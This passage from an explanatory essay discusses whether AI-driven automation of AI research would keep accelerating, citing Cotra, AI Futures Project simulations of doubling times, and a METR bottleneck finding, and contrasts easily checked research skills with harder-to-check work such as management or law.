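The acceleration may or may not be self-reinforcing. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project modelled a company that had fully automated its research and could speed it up further only through better research judgement. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, so the feedback weakened. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 30% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 20 months.

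Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted evidence.

Only usefulness in AI research feeds back in this way. Much of that research is unusually easy to check, since a researcher can run an experiment and look at the score. AI could therefore keep speeding up its own progress on benchmarks while improving more slowly at management or law, and the gap for those jobs would widen faster than before. Or automated researchers might find ways to train AI on work that is hard to check, which would close the gap. The AI Futures Project describes its model's step from research ability to general ability as very rough, and its forecast for white-collar work depends on that step.
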